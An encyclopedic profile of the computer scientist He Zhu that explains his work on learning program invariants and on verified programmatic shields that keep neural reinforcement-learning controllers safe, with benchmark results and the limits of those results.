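# He Zhu: from program verification to verifiable reinforcement learning

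## Career, collaborators and stated aims

He Zhu (He is the given name) is a computer scientist who works on proving that software behaves safely. Since about 2019, this work has mostly been on software that has learned its behaviour. Zhu joined Rutgers University in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in 2019 and was an assistant professor there in 2026. Zhu's research combines formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs, and machine learning, in which programs improve from data, usually without any proof of how they will behave.

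Zhu has combined learning and verification in much the same way since graduate school. A learning algorithm guesses either a description of what a program does or a control program. A proof tool then checks the guess, and Zhu keeps it only if the proof succeeds. A bad guess wastes time, but a correct check will still reject an unsafe program.

### The basic terms

A thermostat can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees. Every minute, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on if the reading is below 20, and off otherwise. The room warms by at most half a degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by at most half a degree a minute when it is off.

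A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or controller must do or must never do. For the thermostat, it could be that the room must stay between 15 and 25 degrees. An engineer could test this by running the thermostat for a week. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification in every case the model covers, including those nobody tested. The model in this example is the pair of half-degree limits. If an open window makes the room lose two degrees a minute, the proof no longer applies.

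Such proofs usually rely on an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out all bad states. A first guess might be that the temperature stays between 15 and 20. That holds at the start and excludes the bad states, but at 19.9 degrees the heater is on, and a minute later the room may be at 20.4. This failure is a *counterexample*, and it shows which way to loosen the guess. The condition 19.5 ≤ T ≤ 20.5 works. The heater is on from 19.5 up to 20 and off from 20 to 20.5. In both cases the next reading is between 19.5 and 20.5, so the temperature never leaves this range.

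*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A learning thermostat, for example, might gain points for comfort and lose them for fuel use. The system learns a *policy*, a rule that maps the current state to an action. The policy above fits on one line, but in modern reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, made up of thousands or millions of numbers from which nobody can simply read off the rule. The short argument about the band then no longer applies. Much of Zhu's research aims to make arguments of that kind possible again.

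### From Tsinghua to Rutgers

Several researchers are named He Zhu. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this one as *He Zhu 0001*, separately from namesakes in Calgary and Queensland. The two earliest papers in the record, from 2009 and 2010, predate Zhu's time at Purdue, but they are by the same person, since Zhu listed both in a 2016 conference profile. Both give Zhu's affiliation as the School of Software at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the same as that of co-authors Fei He and Ming Gu.

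The 2009 paper, *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, already pairs a learning algorithm with a model checker. Model checking verifies a system by exploring its possible states, but it breaks down on large systems because they have too many states. One remedy is to divide the system in two and verify each part under assumptions about the other. To decide where to divide it, Zhu and colleagues used a data-mining algorithm to find variables that depend on one another, and tried to keep those variables in the same part. On one benchmark, this reduced verification time to 0.65 seconds, from 113.8 with an earlier way of dividing the system. On another, it increased the time from 4.11 seconds to 19.93. The verdict is sound in both cases because the proof rule is valid wherever the system is divided.

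A year later, in *Compositional Abstraction Refinement for Timed Systems* (2010), the same group verified simplified copies of real-time systems with some of the clocks removed. If the copy is safe, so is the original. If the model checker finds a failure in the copy, the method tests whether the original can fail in the same way. If it can't, the method restores some of the missing detail and tries again. Zhu's later systems repeatedly use counterexamples to guide the next attempt.

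Zhu completed a PhD under Suresh Jagannathan at Purdue University in August 2016. The dissertation, *Learning Program Specifications from Sample Runs*, is about discovering a program's specifications by observing it run, then checking them automatically. The acceptance form lists Jagannathan as committee chair and Tiark Rompf, Dongyan Xu and Xiangyu Zhang as the other members. In the acknowledgements, Zhu also thanks Aditya Nori as a committee member, though the form does not list Nori. That year, Zhu also received Purdue's Maurice H. Halstead Memorial Award for research in software engineering.

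Zhu then became a researcher at the company Galois. A talk from that period, *Automated Program Verification via Data-Driven Inference*, marks the shift in Zhu's work from ordinary programs to learned systems. Zhu proposed treating a software verifier as "a source of data" that gives a learner examples and counterexamples. The first half of the talk applied this idea to ordinary programs. The second half applied it to a neural network controlling a physical machine, by finding a short program that imitates the network and that a verifier can prove safe. Zhu named two aims: using machine learning to verify software such as operating systems and distributed systems, and using verification to make machine learning safe. Zhu has mostly pursued the second, and almost everything Zhu has published since 2018 concerns learned systems.

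Two papers with Stephen Magill, a principal scientist at Galois, show Zhu's move from program verification to verifiable reinforcement learning. The 2018 paper describes a solver that learns invariants for ordinary programs, and the 2019 paper puts a verified program beside a neural controller. Both won distinguished paper awards at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. The 2019 paper was one of six winners among 76 accepted papers, from 274 submissions, according to the Rutgers Department of Computer Science's *He Zhu receives PLDI 2019 Distinguished Paper Award*. Zhu was then new to the Rutgers faculty.

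### Collaborators and students

Jagannathan is Zhu's longest-standing co-author. Their joint papers run from type inference for functional programs in 2013 to a 2022 paper on protecting learned controllers from attacks on their observations. Nori co-wrote two papers in 2015 on inferring types that carry a logical condition, such as "an integer that is at least zero". Gustavo Petri worked with Zhu and Jagannathan on proofs about concurrent programs in 2015 and, by then at Paris Diderot University, on *Automatically Learning Shape Specifications* (2016), which is about data structures such as lists and trees. Zikang Xiong, a doctoral student at Purdue in 2019, co-wrote that year's controller paper and two later ones on attacks against learned controllers.

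The papers with Yongfeng Zhang differ somewhat from Zhu's other work. Those from 2022 are about recommendation systems, and two from 2024 are about agents built on large language models. One of these two, *Formal-LLM*, combines formal and natural language to make such agents easier to control, which is close to Zhu's main interest. Kostas Bekris and Abdeslam Boularias, fellow computer science professors at Rutgers, share a robotics grant with Zhu, but as of April 2026 dblp listed no joint paper with either.

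Zhu names six students on the group's home page, and most of the papers since 2021 are by Zhu and one or more of them:

- Guofeng Cui has worked mainly on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets given requirements.
- Yuning Wang has worked on verifying controllers during training.
- Wenjie Qiu has worked on programmatic policies, which are short readable programs that take the place of a neural network.
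- Yuanlin Duan and Wensen Mao have worked on how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment.
- Zining Fan has worked on learning from demonstrations of tasks stated in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and repetition, such as "keep visiting A and B in turn, and never enter C".

### What the grants pay for

Zhu's funding gives a fair picture of the research's direction. The main funder is the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, with additional funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

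| Year | Funder | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NSF | Formal Symbolic Reasoning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems | not published by Zhu |
| 2020 | DARPA | Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems | not published by Zhu |
| 2021 | NSF | Synthesis and Verification for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning | not published by Zhu |
| 2025 | NSF | Abstraction Refinement-guided Program Synthesis for Verifiable Robot Learning | $899,109 |
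| 2026 | NSF (CAREER) | Structured Learning and Verification of Control Policies for Linear Temporal Logic Objectives | $395,821 |

The 2025 award, shared with Bekris and Boularias, is worth $900,000 over three years, according to the Rutgers Department of Computer Science's *CS Professors He Zhu, Kostas Bekris, and Abdeslam Boularias receive NSF Award*. The award data for NSF's *FMitF* (Formal Methods in the Field) give the exact sum and list Zhu as principal investigator, with a term from September 2025 to August 2028. Zhu also has a CAREER award, an NSF grant for early-career faculty. Its details come from a grant-listing site that reproduces the abstract of NSF's *Structured Learning and Verification of Control Policies for Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*. The only date there is April 30, 2031, probably the end of a five-year term that began in spring 2026.

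With each NSF project, Zhu has the learner do more of the work that a human engineer used to do. The 2020 project, judging by its title, concerns reasoning about deep learning systems. In the 2021 project, the learner writes the controller as a program. In the 2025 project, it also works out the concepts the program needs, such as whether a cube is in the robot's gripper. In one of the CAREER project's three parts, the learner infers the task specification from demonstrations, as a temporal-logic objective.

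A proof shows only that a controller meets its specification. If a learner infers the wrong specification from a few demonstrations, the proof can be flawless while the robot does something nobody wanted. Inferring specifications is a reasonable aim, since few people who want a robot to do something can write temporal logic, but somebody still has to read the inferred formula and agree with it. The NSF abstract also promises "probabilistic guarantees in black-box settings", where no equations for the environment are available. A high probability of safety is a weaker result than safety in every case the model covers, but it may be the best result available for most real robots.

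### Zhu's stated aims

Zhu explains the reasoning behind this work in *He Zhu's Research Statement* (2025). He describes the field of neurosymbolic programming, in which researchers build systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs that people can read and reason about. Learning then becomes a search for a program that scores well on the task and satisfies formal constraints.

Zhu criticizes black-box learning as hard to trust and inefficient. A neural network is hard to interpret and verify, which matters if it is moving a heavy robotic arm near people. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task must also succeed by chance before it can learn anything, and the number of attempts this takes grows exponentially with the length of the task. A program with a loop reduces the number of attempts because once the agent has learned to handle one object, the loop repeats the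 procedure for the others.

Zhu acknowledges that the alternative has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the symbols, which Zhu says takes expert knowledge and often scales badly. The number of candidate programs grows very rapidly as programs get longer. Proofs also get harder, because they have to cover both the discrete steps of the program and the continuous motion of the robot. Black-box training avoids the first two problems, which is a large part of why people use it. Zhu thinks learning can also take over the choice of symbols, and the 2025 grant funds work on this.

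Zhu wants verification to be a "continual process—not an afterthought". The usual practice is to train a model without considering whether it can be verified, and to check it at the end. If the check fails, the engineer has little idea how to repair the controller. With the verifier inside the training loop, the learner can use each failed proof in the next round and move towards controllers that are easier to prove safe. Another reason to keep checking is that a robot that goes on learning in a home or a factory keeps changing its policy, and a proof about the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one. The drawback is that verification is slow, and a training loop may need to run it many times.

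In Zhu's plans, large language models, like every other learner, propose candidate solutions. Zhu calls them "semantic priors", meaning sources of plausible first drafts. Given a description of a task, a model sketches the structure of a program. The sketch may be noisy or incomplete, so other methods then learn the low-level movements and use verification to refine the draft. Zhu reports only preliminary evidence that this works. The statement is also dismissive of language models that write robot programs unaided, on the grounds that they struggle with complicated control flow, but the example it cites is a system from 2023, and language models have become much better programmers since. Their improvement weakens the complaint about control flow but does little to weaken the argument for checking, because a fluent program can still be unsafe.

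In the statement, Zhu uses "safety" to mean that a system meets its specification, and does not discuss broader AI risk, alignment or regulation. Zhu also wants to learn robot programs from large stores of recorded data, which would reduce costly trials with real machines, and to apply the same methods to automated theorem proving. Finally, Zhu proposes returning to ordinary software, using a learner that would compare a program's successful and failed runs to infer which properties a verifier should try to prove.

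## Learning program specifications from data at Purdue and Galois

Zhu's work at Purdue and Galois was mostly about ordinary programs. In his approach, a learner uses a finite number of runs to propose a formula, which a checker then accepts or rejects. Because the proof never relies on those runs, it can cover every possible run of the program.

### Why invariants are hard to find

A verifier needs a specification and, for each loop, an inductive invariant. According to Zhu's dissertation abstract, people who try to write specifications by hand often fail. Static analysis, which infers specifications from a program's text without running the program, often produces ones too poor to help a verifier.

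*A Data-Driven CHC Solver* (Zhu, Magill and Jagannathan, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a short loop that starts with x = 1 and y = 0. Each pass sets x to x + y and then adds 1 to y. The task is to prove that x is at least y when the loop stops, which can be after any number of passes. The first few values of (x, y) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3) and (7, 4), so the claim looks right.

The natural first guess at an invariant is the claim itself, x ≥ y. It holds at the start, but the loop doesn't always preserve it: (0, 0) satisfies the guess and leads to (0, 1), which doesn't. The program never reaches (0, 0), and adding x ≥ 1 excludes it. But (1, −5) satisfies both conditions and leads to (−4, −4), where x is below 1. Adding y ≥ 0 fixes this, and a little algebra proves it for infinitely many runs. If x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0, then x + y is at least 1 and y + 1 is at least 0. Also, x +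 y is at least 1 + y, so the new x is at least the new y.

A person can find this invariant in a minute or two. Spacer, then a state-of-the-art solver based on logical deduction, timed out on it. It kept producing counterexamples without ever generalizing from them to a formula that would always hold.

### Types learned from test runs

The specifications in Zhu's dissertation are refinement types, which are ordinary types with a logical condition attached. For example, the ordinary type of a function that averages numbers might specify only that it takes a list of numbers and returns a number, so the function can still crash on an empty list. A refinement type can also require the list to have at least one element, so a type checker can reject any call that might pass an empty one.

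To find such conditions, Zhu's tools run the program on test inputs and record each function's inputs and outputs. A learner looks for a formula that fits the records, and the tool adds it to the function's type. The type checker then tries to prove the formula using an SMT solver. This is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true and, if so, supplies values that make it true. If the proof fails, the tool uses the failure to find new states to learn from and repeats the process.

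*Learning Refinement Types*, by Zhu, Nori and Jagannathan, applied this loop in 2015 to programs that pass functions to other functions. The programmer supplies an assertion, a condition that must hold at a particular point in the program. Random tests supply good states, and the tool finds bad states by working backwards from the assertion to values that would violate it. The learner then picks the smallest set of simple conditions that separates good states from bad ones, on the theory that a simple formula is more likely to hold for unseen runs.

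In one example, a function finds the maximum of three numbers x, y and z, and takes as a further argument the function that picks the larger of two numbers. Suppose the only test so far used 1, 2 and 3. The result is 3, so the learner wrongly concludes that the result is always strictly greater than x. The type checker can't prove this, so the tool searches for an input on which the result equals x, runs the program on 3, 2 and 1, and weakens the condition to "at least x". The tool also has to learn a tighter condition for the function that picks the larger number. Requiring only that its result be at least as big as both arguments isn't enough, because a function that returned something bigger than either would also satisfy that condition.

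The 2015 tool considers only linear conditions whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 and whose constants come from the program text. Because this leaves a finite number of formulas and the learner never repeats a failed guess, Zhu and colleagues could prove that the search ends with a suitable invariant if the set contains one. If it doesn't, the tool stops without finding one.

They tested the tool on about 100 programs from earlier papers. MoCHi, which verifies the same kind of program without using test runs, took more than a second on eight of its own benchmarks. The new tool was at least twice as fast on all eight, even though MoCHi ran on the faster computer. On one, it took 1.2 seconds and MoCHi took 18.5. For a library of extensible arrays, the new tool needed 15 hand-written annotations, which stated only the properties to prove, while the older LiquidTypes system needed 39.

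### Specifications with no assertion to aim at

Much real code contains no assertions. In 2016, Zhu and colleagues addressed this case with DOrder, a tool that infers how functions rearrange data structures.

DOrder gets its basic conditions from the definition of the data type. For a list, one value can come before another. For a tree, one value can lie below another on the left, below it on the right, or in a separate branch. The tool runs the program on random inputs, records which of these conditions hold for each pair of values, and looks for a rule that connects the input to the output.

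One of their examples flattens a tree into a list, using a helper function that adds the tree's values to the front of the list built so far. From sample runs, DOrder learned that the helper's output contains the tree's values in left-to-right order, followed by the existing list in its original order. The type checker then proved this for all trees and lists.

More testing doesn't always fix a bad guess. Suppose the learner had proposed a simpler rule for the same function: if u comes before v in the output, then both came from the tree, or both came from the old list, or u came from the tree and v from the list. This rule is true, so no test will refute it. But it leaves out the order of two values from the same tree, which the proof needs to get from one recursive call to the next. A learner that prefers the simplest formula could get stuck on this rule forever. DOrder avoids this by ruling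 out any combination of its chosen conditions that it hasn't seen in a run, which gives it stronger formulas. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the type checker rejects a guess, some new test will refute it, as long as the set of possible formulas contains an inductive invariant and the underlying solver is complete.

DOrder inferred and verified specifications for 24 programs without any annotations. It inferred that sorting functions return sorted lists and that several kinds of search tree keep their values in order. The hardest case, a self-balancing search tree called a red-black tree, whose deletion code is known for being intricate, took 391 seconds, mostly for checking. The tool can't handle specifications that mix shape with arithmetic on positions, such as "return the elements from position 3 to position 7".

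Someone still has to read the specifications DOrder learns, as with those inferred from demonstrations. If a sorting function sorts in the wrong direction, DOrder could in principle learn and prove that the function always sorts that way.

### The 2018 solver

At Galois, Zhu worked on C programs with nested loops and recursive functions, which may need many invariants at once. The resulting solver, LinearArbitrary, takes its problems as constrained Horn clauses. A constrained Horn clause is an "if … then" statement. The "if" part contains ordinary conditions and any number of unknown formulas, and the "then" part contains either one unknown formula or a known condition. For the loop with x and y, with p as the unknown invariant, the clauses amount to this:

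- If x = 1 and y = 0, then p(x, y).
- If p(x, y), then p(x + y, y + 1).
- If p(x, y), then x + y ≥ y + 1.
- If x = 1 and y = 0, then x ≥ y.

Solving the clauses means finding a formula for p that makes all of them true for all values of x and y. Here the formula x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 is enough. The earlier version also needed x ≥ y, which is unnecessary here because these clauses check the assertion separately.

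LinearArbitrary gathers samples without test inputs. It starts by letting p be true everywhere and uses the SMT solver Z3 to find a case that breaks one of the clauses. Z3 might return (0, 0), which breaks the third clause. The program isn't known to reach (0, 0), so LinearArbitrary provisionally marks it as a negative sample, and the learner generates a formula that excludes it. If that formula also excludes (1, 0), the first clause fails. That clause describes the program's starting state, so (1, 0) becomes a positive sample, a state that p must include.

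In general, a state in the "then" part becomes positive only if every state in the "if" part is already positive. Otherwise, the states in the "if" part that aren't known to be positive become provisional negatives. This rule matters for functions that call themselves more than once. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a Fibonacci function, in which the results for 1 and 2 together determine the result for 3. If a guess accepts the first two results and rejects the third, it isn't obvious which label to change. Under the rule, the third becomes positive if the first two already are. Each positive sample can therefore be derived from the program's starting cases. The negatives are only guesses, so whenever the solver finds a new positive sample for a formula, it discards that formula's negatives and restarts the formula from "true".

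The learner builds its formula with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points with a straight line (or a flat surface, with more variables). One line often isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, the first line gives x + y ≤ −1, which leaves three positive points on the wrong side. A second line gives x + y ≥ 1 and leaves only (0, 0) still to be covered. Two more lines, one on each side of that point, give a strip where x and y differ by at most 1. The learner joins the pieces with "and" and "or", and can build any combination of linear conditions this way.

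The combined formula separates all the samples, but that doesn't prove the program correct. The program moves y one step towards zero on each pass, adds 1 to x if y was positive and subtracts 1 if it was negative, and asserts that x is never zero after a pass. The formula accepts x = −1, y = 5, and one more pass makes x zero. The checker has to find cases like this, and each one becomes another sample for the learner.

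Formulas built in this way can also get complicated. On another small program, the first stage produced five conditions, one of them −10i − x + 5y + 6n + 7 ≥ 0, and the result wasn't an invariant. So LinearArbitrary passes the conditions to a decision tree, which sorts the samples with one test at a time, favoring the tests that split them most cleanly. From the same samples, the tree kept two of the quantities and adjusted their limits, which gave x = i and 0 ≤ 2x − i − 2y ≤ 1, enough for the proof. Without this second stage, LinearArbitrary ran out of time on most of the benchmarks.

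The loop stops if Z3 finds no case that breaks any clause, in which case the program is safe and the formulas are the proof. It also stops if a chain of positive samples leads to a violated assertion, in which case the program has a real bug and the chain shows how to reach it. The loop may also never end. The 2015 tool's guarantee doesn't carry over, because LinearArbitrary places no limit on the coefficients or the size of the formula. A "safe" verdict still can't be wrong if Z3 and the translation into clauses are correct.

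Zhu and colleagues tested LinearArbitrary on 381 C programs with a limit of three minutes each. It solved 368, compared with 309 for Duality, 303 for Spacer and 300 for GPDR, three solvers that rely on logical deduction. When the other solvers did finish, they were generally faster. On a set of 679 larger programs, LinearArbitrary solved 644, and UAutomizer, which had won the 2017 software verification competition, solved 403. Nearly all of that gap comes from one category, product lines, which made up 597 of the programs. In the other three categories combined, LinearArbitrary solved 55 and UAutomizer 46, and UAutomizer did better in one of the three. Zhu and colleagues also chose programs that don't require reasoning about dynamically allocated memory, which LinearArbitrary couldn't handle.

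### How learned invariants compare with deduced ones

The main objection to learning specifications from data is that deduction may work better. Luo and Si (2023), in *Chronosymbolic Learning*, report that symbolic solvers, which reason directly about the clauses, generally outperform solvers that learn from data. They argue that a learner ignores information that is explicit in the clauses and has to rediscover it one sample at a time. Symbolic solvers, however, can get stuck on local details and miss a pattern that is obvious in the data.

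They ran several solvers on 288 problems, with a limit of six minutes each. GSpacer is a later version of Spacer with extra rules for spotting general patterns. Their own solver, the hybrid, combines the two approaches.

| Solver | Approach | Solved in 2018 test (of 381) | Solved in 2023 test (of 288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearArbitrary | learning | 368 | 187 |
| Spacer | symbolic | 303 | 184 |
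| GSpacer | symbolic | not in test | 220 |
| Hybrid | both | not in test | 237 |

These numbers support the objection only in part. LinearArbitrary was still slightly ahead of Spacer, but its lead shrank from 65 problems to 3, and GSpacer beat it comfortably. The choice of problems clearly matters a lot. The 2023 set includes some non-linear arithmetic, which LinearArbitrary, Spacer and GSpacer all handle badly. Luo and Si also looked at problems from a competition for Horn-clause solvers, many of which are large and full of true-or-false variables. They say symbolic reasoning is inherently better suited to these, and that running a machine-learning step in every round is inefficient. When they removed the largest problems, their hybrid solved 129 of the remaining 208, compared with 130 for GSpacer, even though the hybrid's total included every problem solved by at least one of several configurations.

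The hybrid keeps Zhu's combination of support vector machines and decision trees and adds a simple symbolic reasoner. The reasoner works forwards from the program's start to find states the invariant must include, and backwards from the assertion to find states it must exclude. The learned formula classifies only the remaining states. The reasoner alone solved 131 problems, and the learner alone solved 211. The two solved 216 when run side by side without exchanging information, so most of the hybrid's improvement from 211 to 237 came from the exchange.

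Luo and Si keep the checking half of Zhu's method and have Z3 verify every guess before accepting it. But their results are a good reason to doubt that samples alone are the best source of invariants.

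## Keeping a neural controller safe with a verified program

In the Galois talk, Zhu presented SynthHorn, a system for ordinary programs, and then SynthML, which applied the same method to neural controllers. With ordinary software, the program is fixed and only its invariant is missing, but for neural controllers Zhu also changed what the verifier had to check. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes the full method. The unverified network still runs the machine, but a short verified program takes over for a step whenever the network's next action would take the machine outside the region that the proof covers.

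### The case for verifying the network itself

The obvious alternative is to prove that the network itself is safe. If this works, it is clearly better, because the proof covers the controller that runs the machine, nobody has to build a second controller, and nothing needs checking while the machine is running. There is also no cruder program overriding the network's decisions.

Most tools that attempt this use *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach from its starting states. The tool bounds the actions the network could choose in the starting states, uses the equations of motion to bound the next state, and repeats this for each later step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. But the bounds are never exact and the errors build up, so the sets can grow to include unsafe states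 the real system never enters.

These tools can now handle some realistic problems, though mostly small ones. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. When the car in front brakes, the tool has to prove that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds.

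Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on the 2025 edition of the same suite. The specification held in eight of the 12 cases, and CLIPPER proved six of them, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes for each. None of the five other tools in the comparison could prove the remaining two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle".

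Tools can handle much larger networks if they ignore the machine and check the network on its own. They typically check whether a slight change to an image can change the label the network gives it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that even this "remains an open problem". This kind of check also doesn't show that a controller is safe, because each action changes the next input. A network whose individual outputs all look reasonable can still steer a car off the road after a few hundred steps.

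Zhu and colleagues avoided direct verification in 2019 for much the same reason. They had found the best verifiers of the time ineffective for a controller that has to stay safe indefinitely in a complicated environment. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) reported that state-of-the-art tools couldn't verify a single network from their benchmarks in half an hour. The tools have since become faster, but CLIPPER's benchmarks still last at most 50 steps, whereas an inductive invariant covers any number of steps.

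The problem may persist as tools improve, because the networks are growing too. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Jagannathan co-wrote both this survey and the 2019 paper, so the survey isn't an independent endorsement, but the competition results are consistent with its argument.

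### Imitating the network

The main example in the 2019 paper is an inverted pendulum, a rod that balances on a pivot. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the controller sets how hard to push. The user supplies a template for the program, in this case "return a times the angle plus b times the angular velocity", and the method finds a and b.

Both a and b start at zero. In each round, the search tries a small change to them in a random direction and the opposite change, and simulates the pendulum under each version. A version scores well if its actions are close to the network's in the same states, and it receives a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The search then moves a and b towards the better version. The program it found returns −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. If the angle and angular velocity are both 0.1, the pendulum is leaning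 right and moving right, and the program returns −1.205 − 0.587 = −1.792, which pushes it left.

A formula this simple can't do everything a network can, but the program only has to keep the pendulum safe. Zhu and colleagues guessed that a linear formula would often be enough for that. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller learned to stand up but not to walk efficiently.

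They also tried using reinforcement learning to train the two numbers directly, without the network, on a version of the pendulum with a strict limit on the controller's push. They still had no safe program after many attempts at tuning the training, but quickly found one when they used the network as a guide.

### Proving the program safe

The next step is to find an inductive invariant for the pendulum under the control of this program. The method looks for a polynomial E, a formula in the angle and angular velocity, that meets three conditions:

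- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or less in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

E is positive in every unsafe state. E starts at or below zero and can't rise, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. Control theorists call E a barrier certificate, and the states where E is zero or less form the invariant.

The third condition is stricter than necessary, since an invariant only requires that E doesn't become positive. But with the stricter condition, the average of any two solutions is also a solution, so the search for E is a convex problem, for which fast solvers exist.

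The user sets the maximum degree of E. With two variables and a maximum degree of four, the solver must find 15 coefficients. With 16 variables, it must find 153 coefficients for a maximum degree of two, 4,845 for four and 735,471 for eight.

### When one formula isn't enough

If the solver finds no suitable E, the program may still be safe. The template for E may be too simple, or one linear formula may not work from every starting state. The solver also doesn't provide an example of an unsafe run, so the learner gets less information than LinearArbitrary did.

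Zhu and colleagues pick a starting state and first try to find a program they can verify for all starting states. If that fails, they keep halving the size of the region around the chosen state until a proof succeeds. The program and its invariant become one branch of the final program. An SMT solver then looks for a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and the method builds the next branch around this counterexample.

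They illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a system with position x and velocity y in which the restoring force includes an x³ term. x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first branch returns 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant doesn't cover the starting state (2.249, 2), where its polynomial is about 1,129, above the limit of zero. The method therefore adds a second branch, which returns 0.88x − 2.34y and whose polynomial is about −164 at that state.

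Neither formula is proven safe from every starting state, but the two invariants together cover them all. The final program uses the first formula inside the first invariant and the second formula in the rest of the second invariant. Switching between them is safe because each formula keeps the system inside its own invariant.

### Overriding the network

The shield consists of the verified program and its invariant. At every step, the network proposes an action, and the shield uses the equations of motion to predict the next state. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which is certain to keep the system inside the invariant.

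The safety proof therefore doesn't depend on the network. Even a network that chose its actions at random couldn't take the system out of the region, as long as the equations were right. How well the program imitates the network affects only how often the shield has to override its actions.

The first pendulum test allowed angles up to 90 degrees from upright, and the shield never intervened. Zhu and colleagues then tightened the limit to 30 degrees, as might suit a Segway, and put a similar limit on the angular velocity. They kept the old network and built a new shield. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times on its own and never with the shield. The shield intervened 414 times, or in less than 0.01% of the network's decisions.

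That is still about ten interventions for each unsafe entry. One likely reason is that the invariant is smaller than the safe region, so the shield sometimes overrides harmless actions.

### Results on 15 systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 18 variables. It found a verified program for all of them, in between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, and the shield prevented every safety violation. In seven of the systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened, so they show only that the method can produce a proof and what the shield costs to run. The other eight are more informative:

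| System | Variables | Branches | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% |
| Pendulum (23-degree limit) | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
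| Cart and pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The claim of "low overhead" in the paper's abstract is fair for most of the systems, where the extra running time was between 2.03% and 9.65%, but not for the oscillator, where it was 21.31%.

The oscillator is also the clearest example of a shield intervening unnecessarily. Of its 93,703 interventions, 74% prevented an unsafe action, and the other roughly 24,000 did not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for unsafe states. The network made so many unsafe decisions that the search favored caution over imitating it. In the 8-car platoon, by contrast, every intervention was necessary. The network kept proposing unsafe actions, and the shield had to correct several in a row before the cars reached a state the network could handle.

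The network is worth keeping because Zhu and colleagues found that all 15 systems settled in fewer steps with the shielded network than with the program alone. The cart and pole took 681 steps on average with the shielded network and 1,913 with the program. For the self-driving car, the figures were 146 and 514.

Another advantage of a separate shield is that the engineer can replace it without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, which took at least 25 minutes each, and then changed the environment. When they lengthened the pole on the cart by 15 centimetres, the network failed three times in 1,000 runs. A new shield took about four minutes to build and prevented all three failures with eight interventions. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving car's route, the new shield took under seven minutes to build and kept the car safe, but it intervened about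 108 times a run (108,320 times in total), so the program was doing a noticeable share of the driving. Each new shield also had to be built from equations that included the change, because the old shield offers no guarantee in the changed environment.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the highest power allowed in E. A higher limit generally gives a larger invariant, so the shield intervenes less. For the pendulum, they found no proof within two hours with a limit of two, and raising the limit from four to eight reduced interventions by about a quarter. For the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 6.97% to 26.85% because the shield evaluates a much longer formula at every step. For the 8-car platoon, with its 735,471 possible coefficients, they found no proof within two hours with a limit of eight. They used a limit of four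 for the main tests.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations, because the method uses them both to prove the program safe and to predict the next state at runtime. Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring unknown equations from experiments, and Zhu's later work at Rutgers uses learned environment models. But a proof about a learned model may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

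Even when the equations are known, the proof applies to a simplified version of them. Because E and the program are polynomials, the equations must be too, so for the pendulum Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations. They also divided time into steps, 0.01 seconds long in the tests, and assumed the rate of change stays constant during each one. They acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for strongly nonlinear systems.

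The method can allow for disturbances, such as a curve in the road, if they stay within known limits. Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer can estimate these limits accurately by fitting a probability distribution to observations. This is a reasonable way to estimate them, but it weakens a proof that is supposed to cover every case, since a gust of wind can be stronger than any in the data.

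The user also has to choose suitable templates for the program and for E. The search may never end, because the method can keep shrinking the starting region forever. An endless search is less dangerous than a wrong equation, because it leaves the engineer with no shield rather than a faulty one.

All the tests were simulations, so they can't show how well the equations would describe a real quadcopter. They confirm that the shield works when the equations are right, which the proof already implies, and they give useful figures for its overhead.

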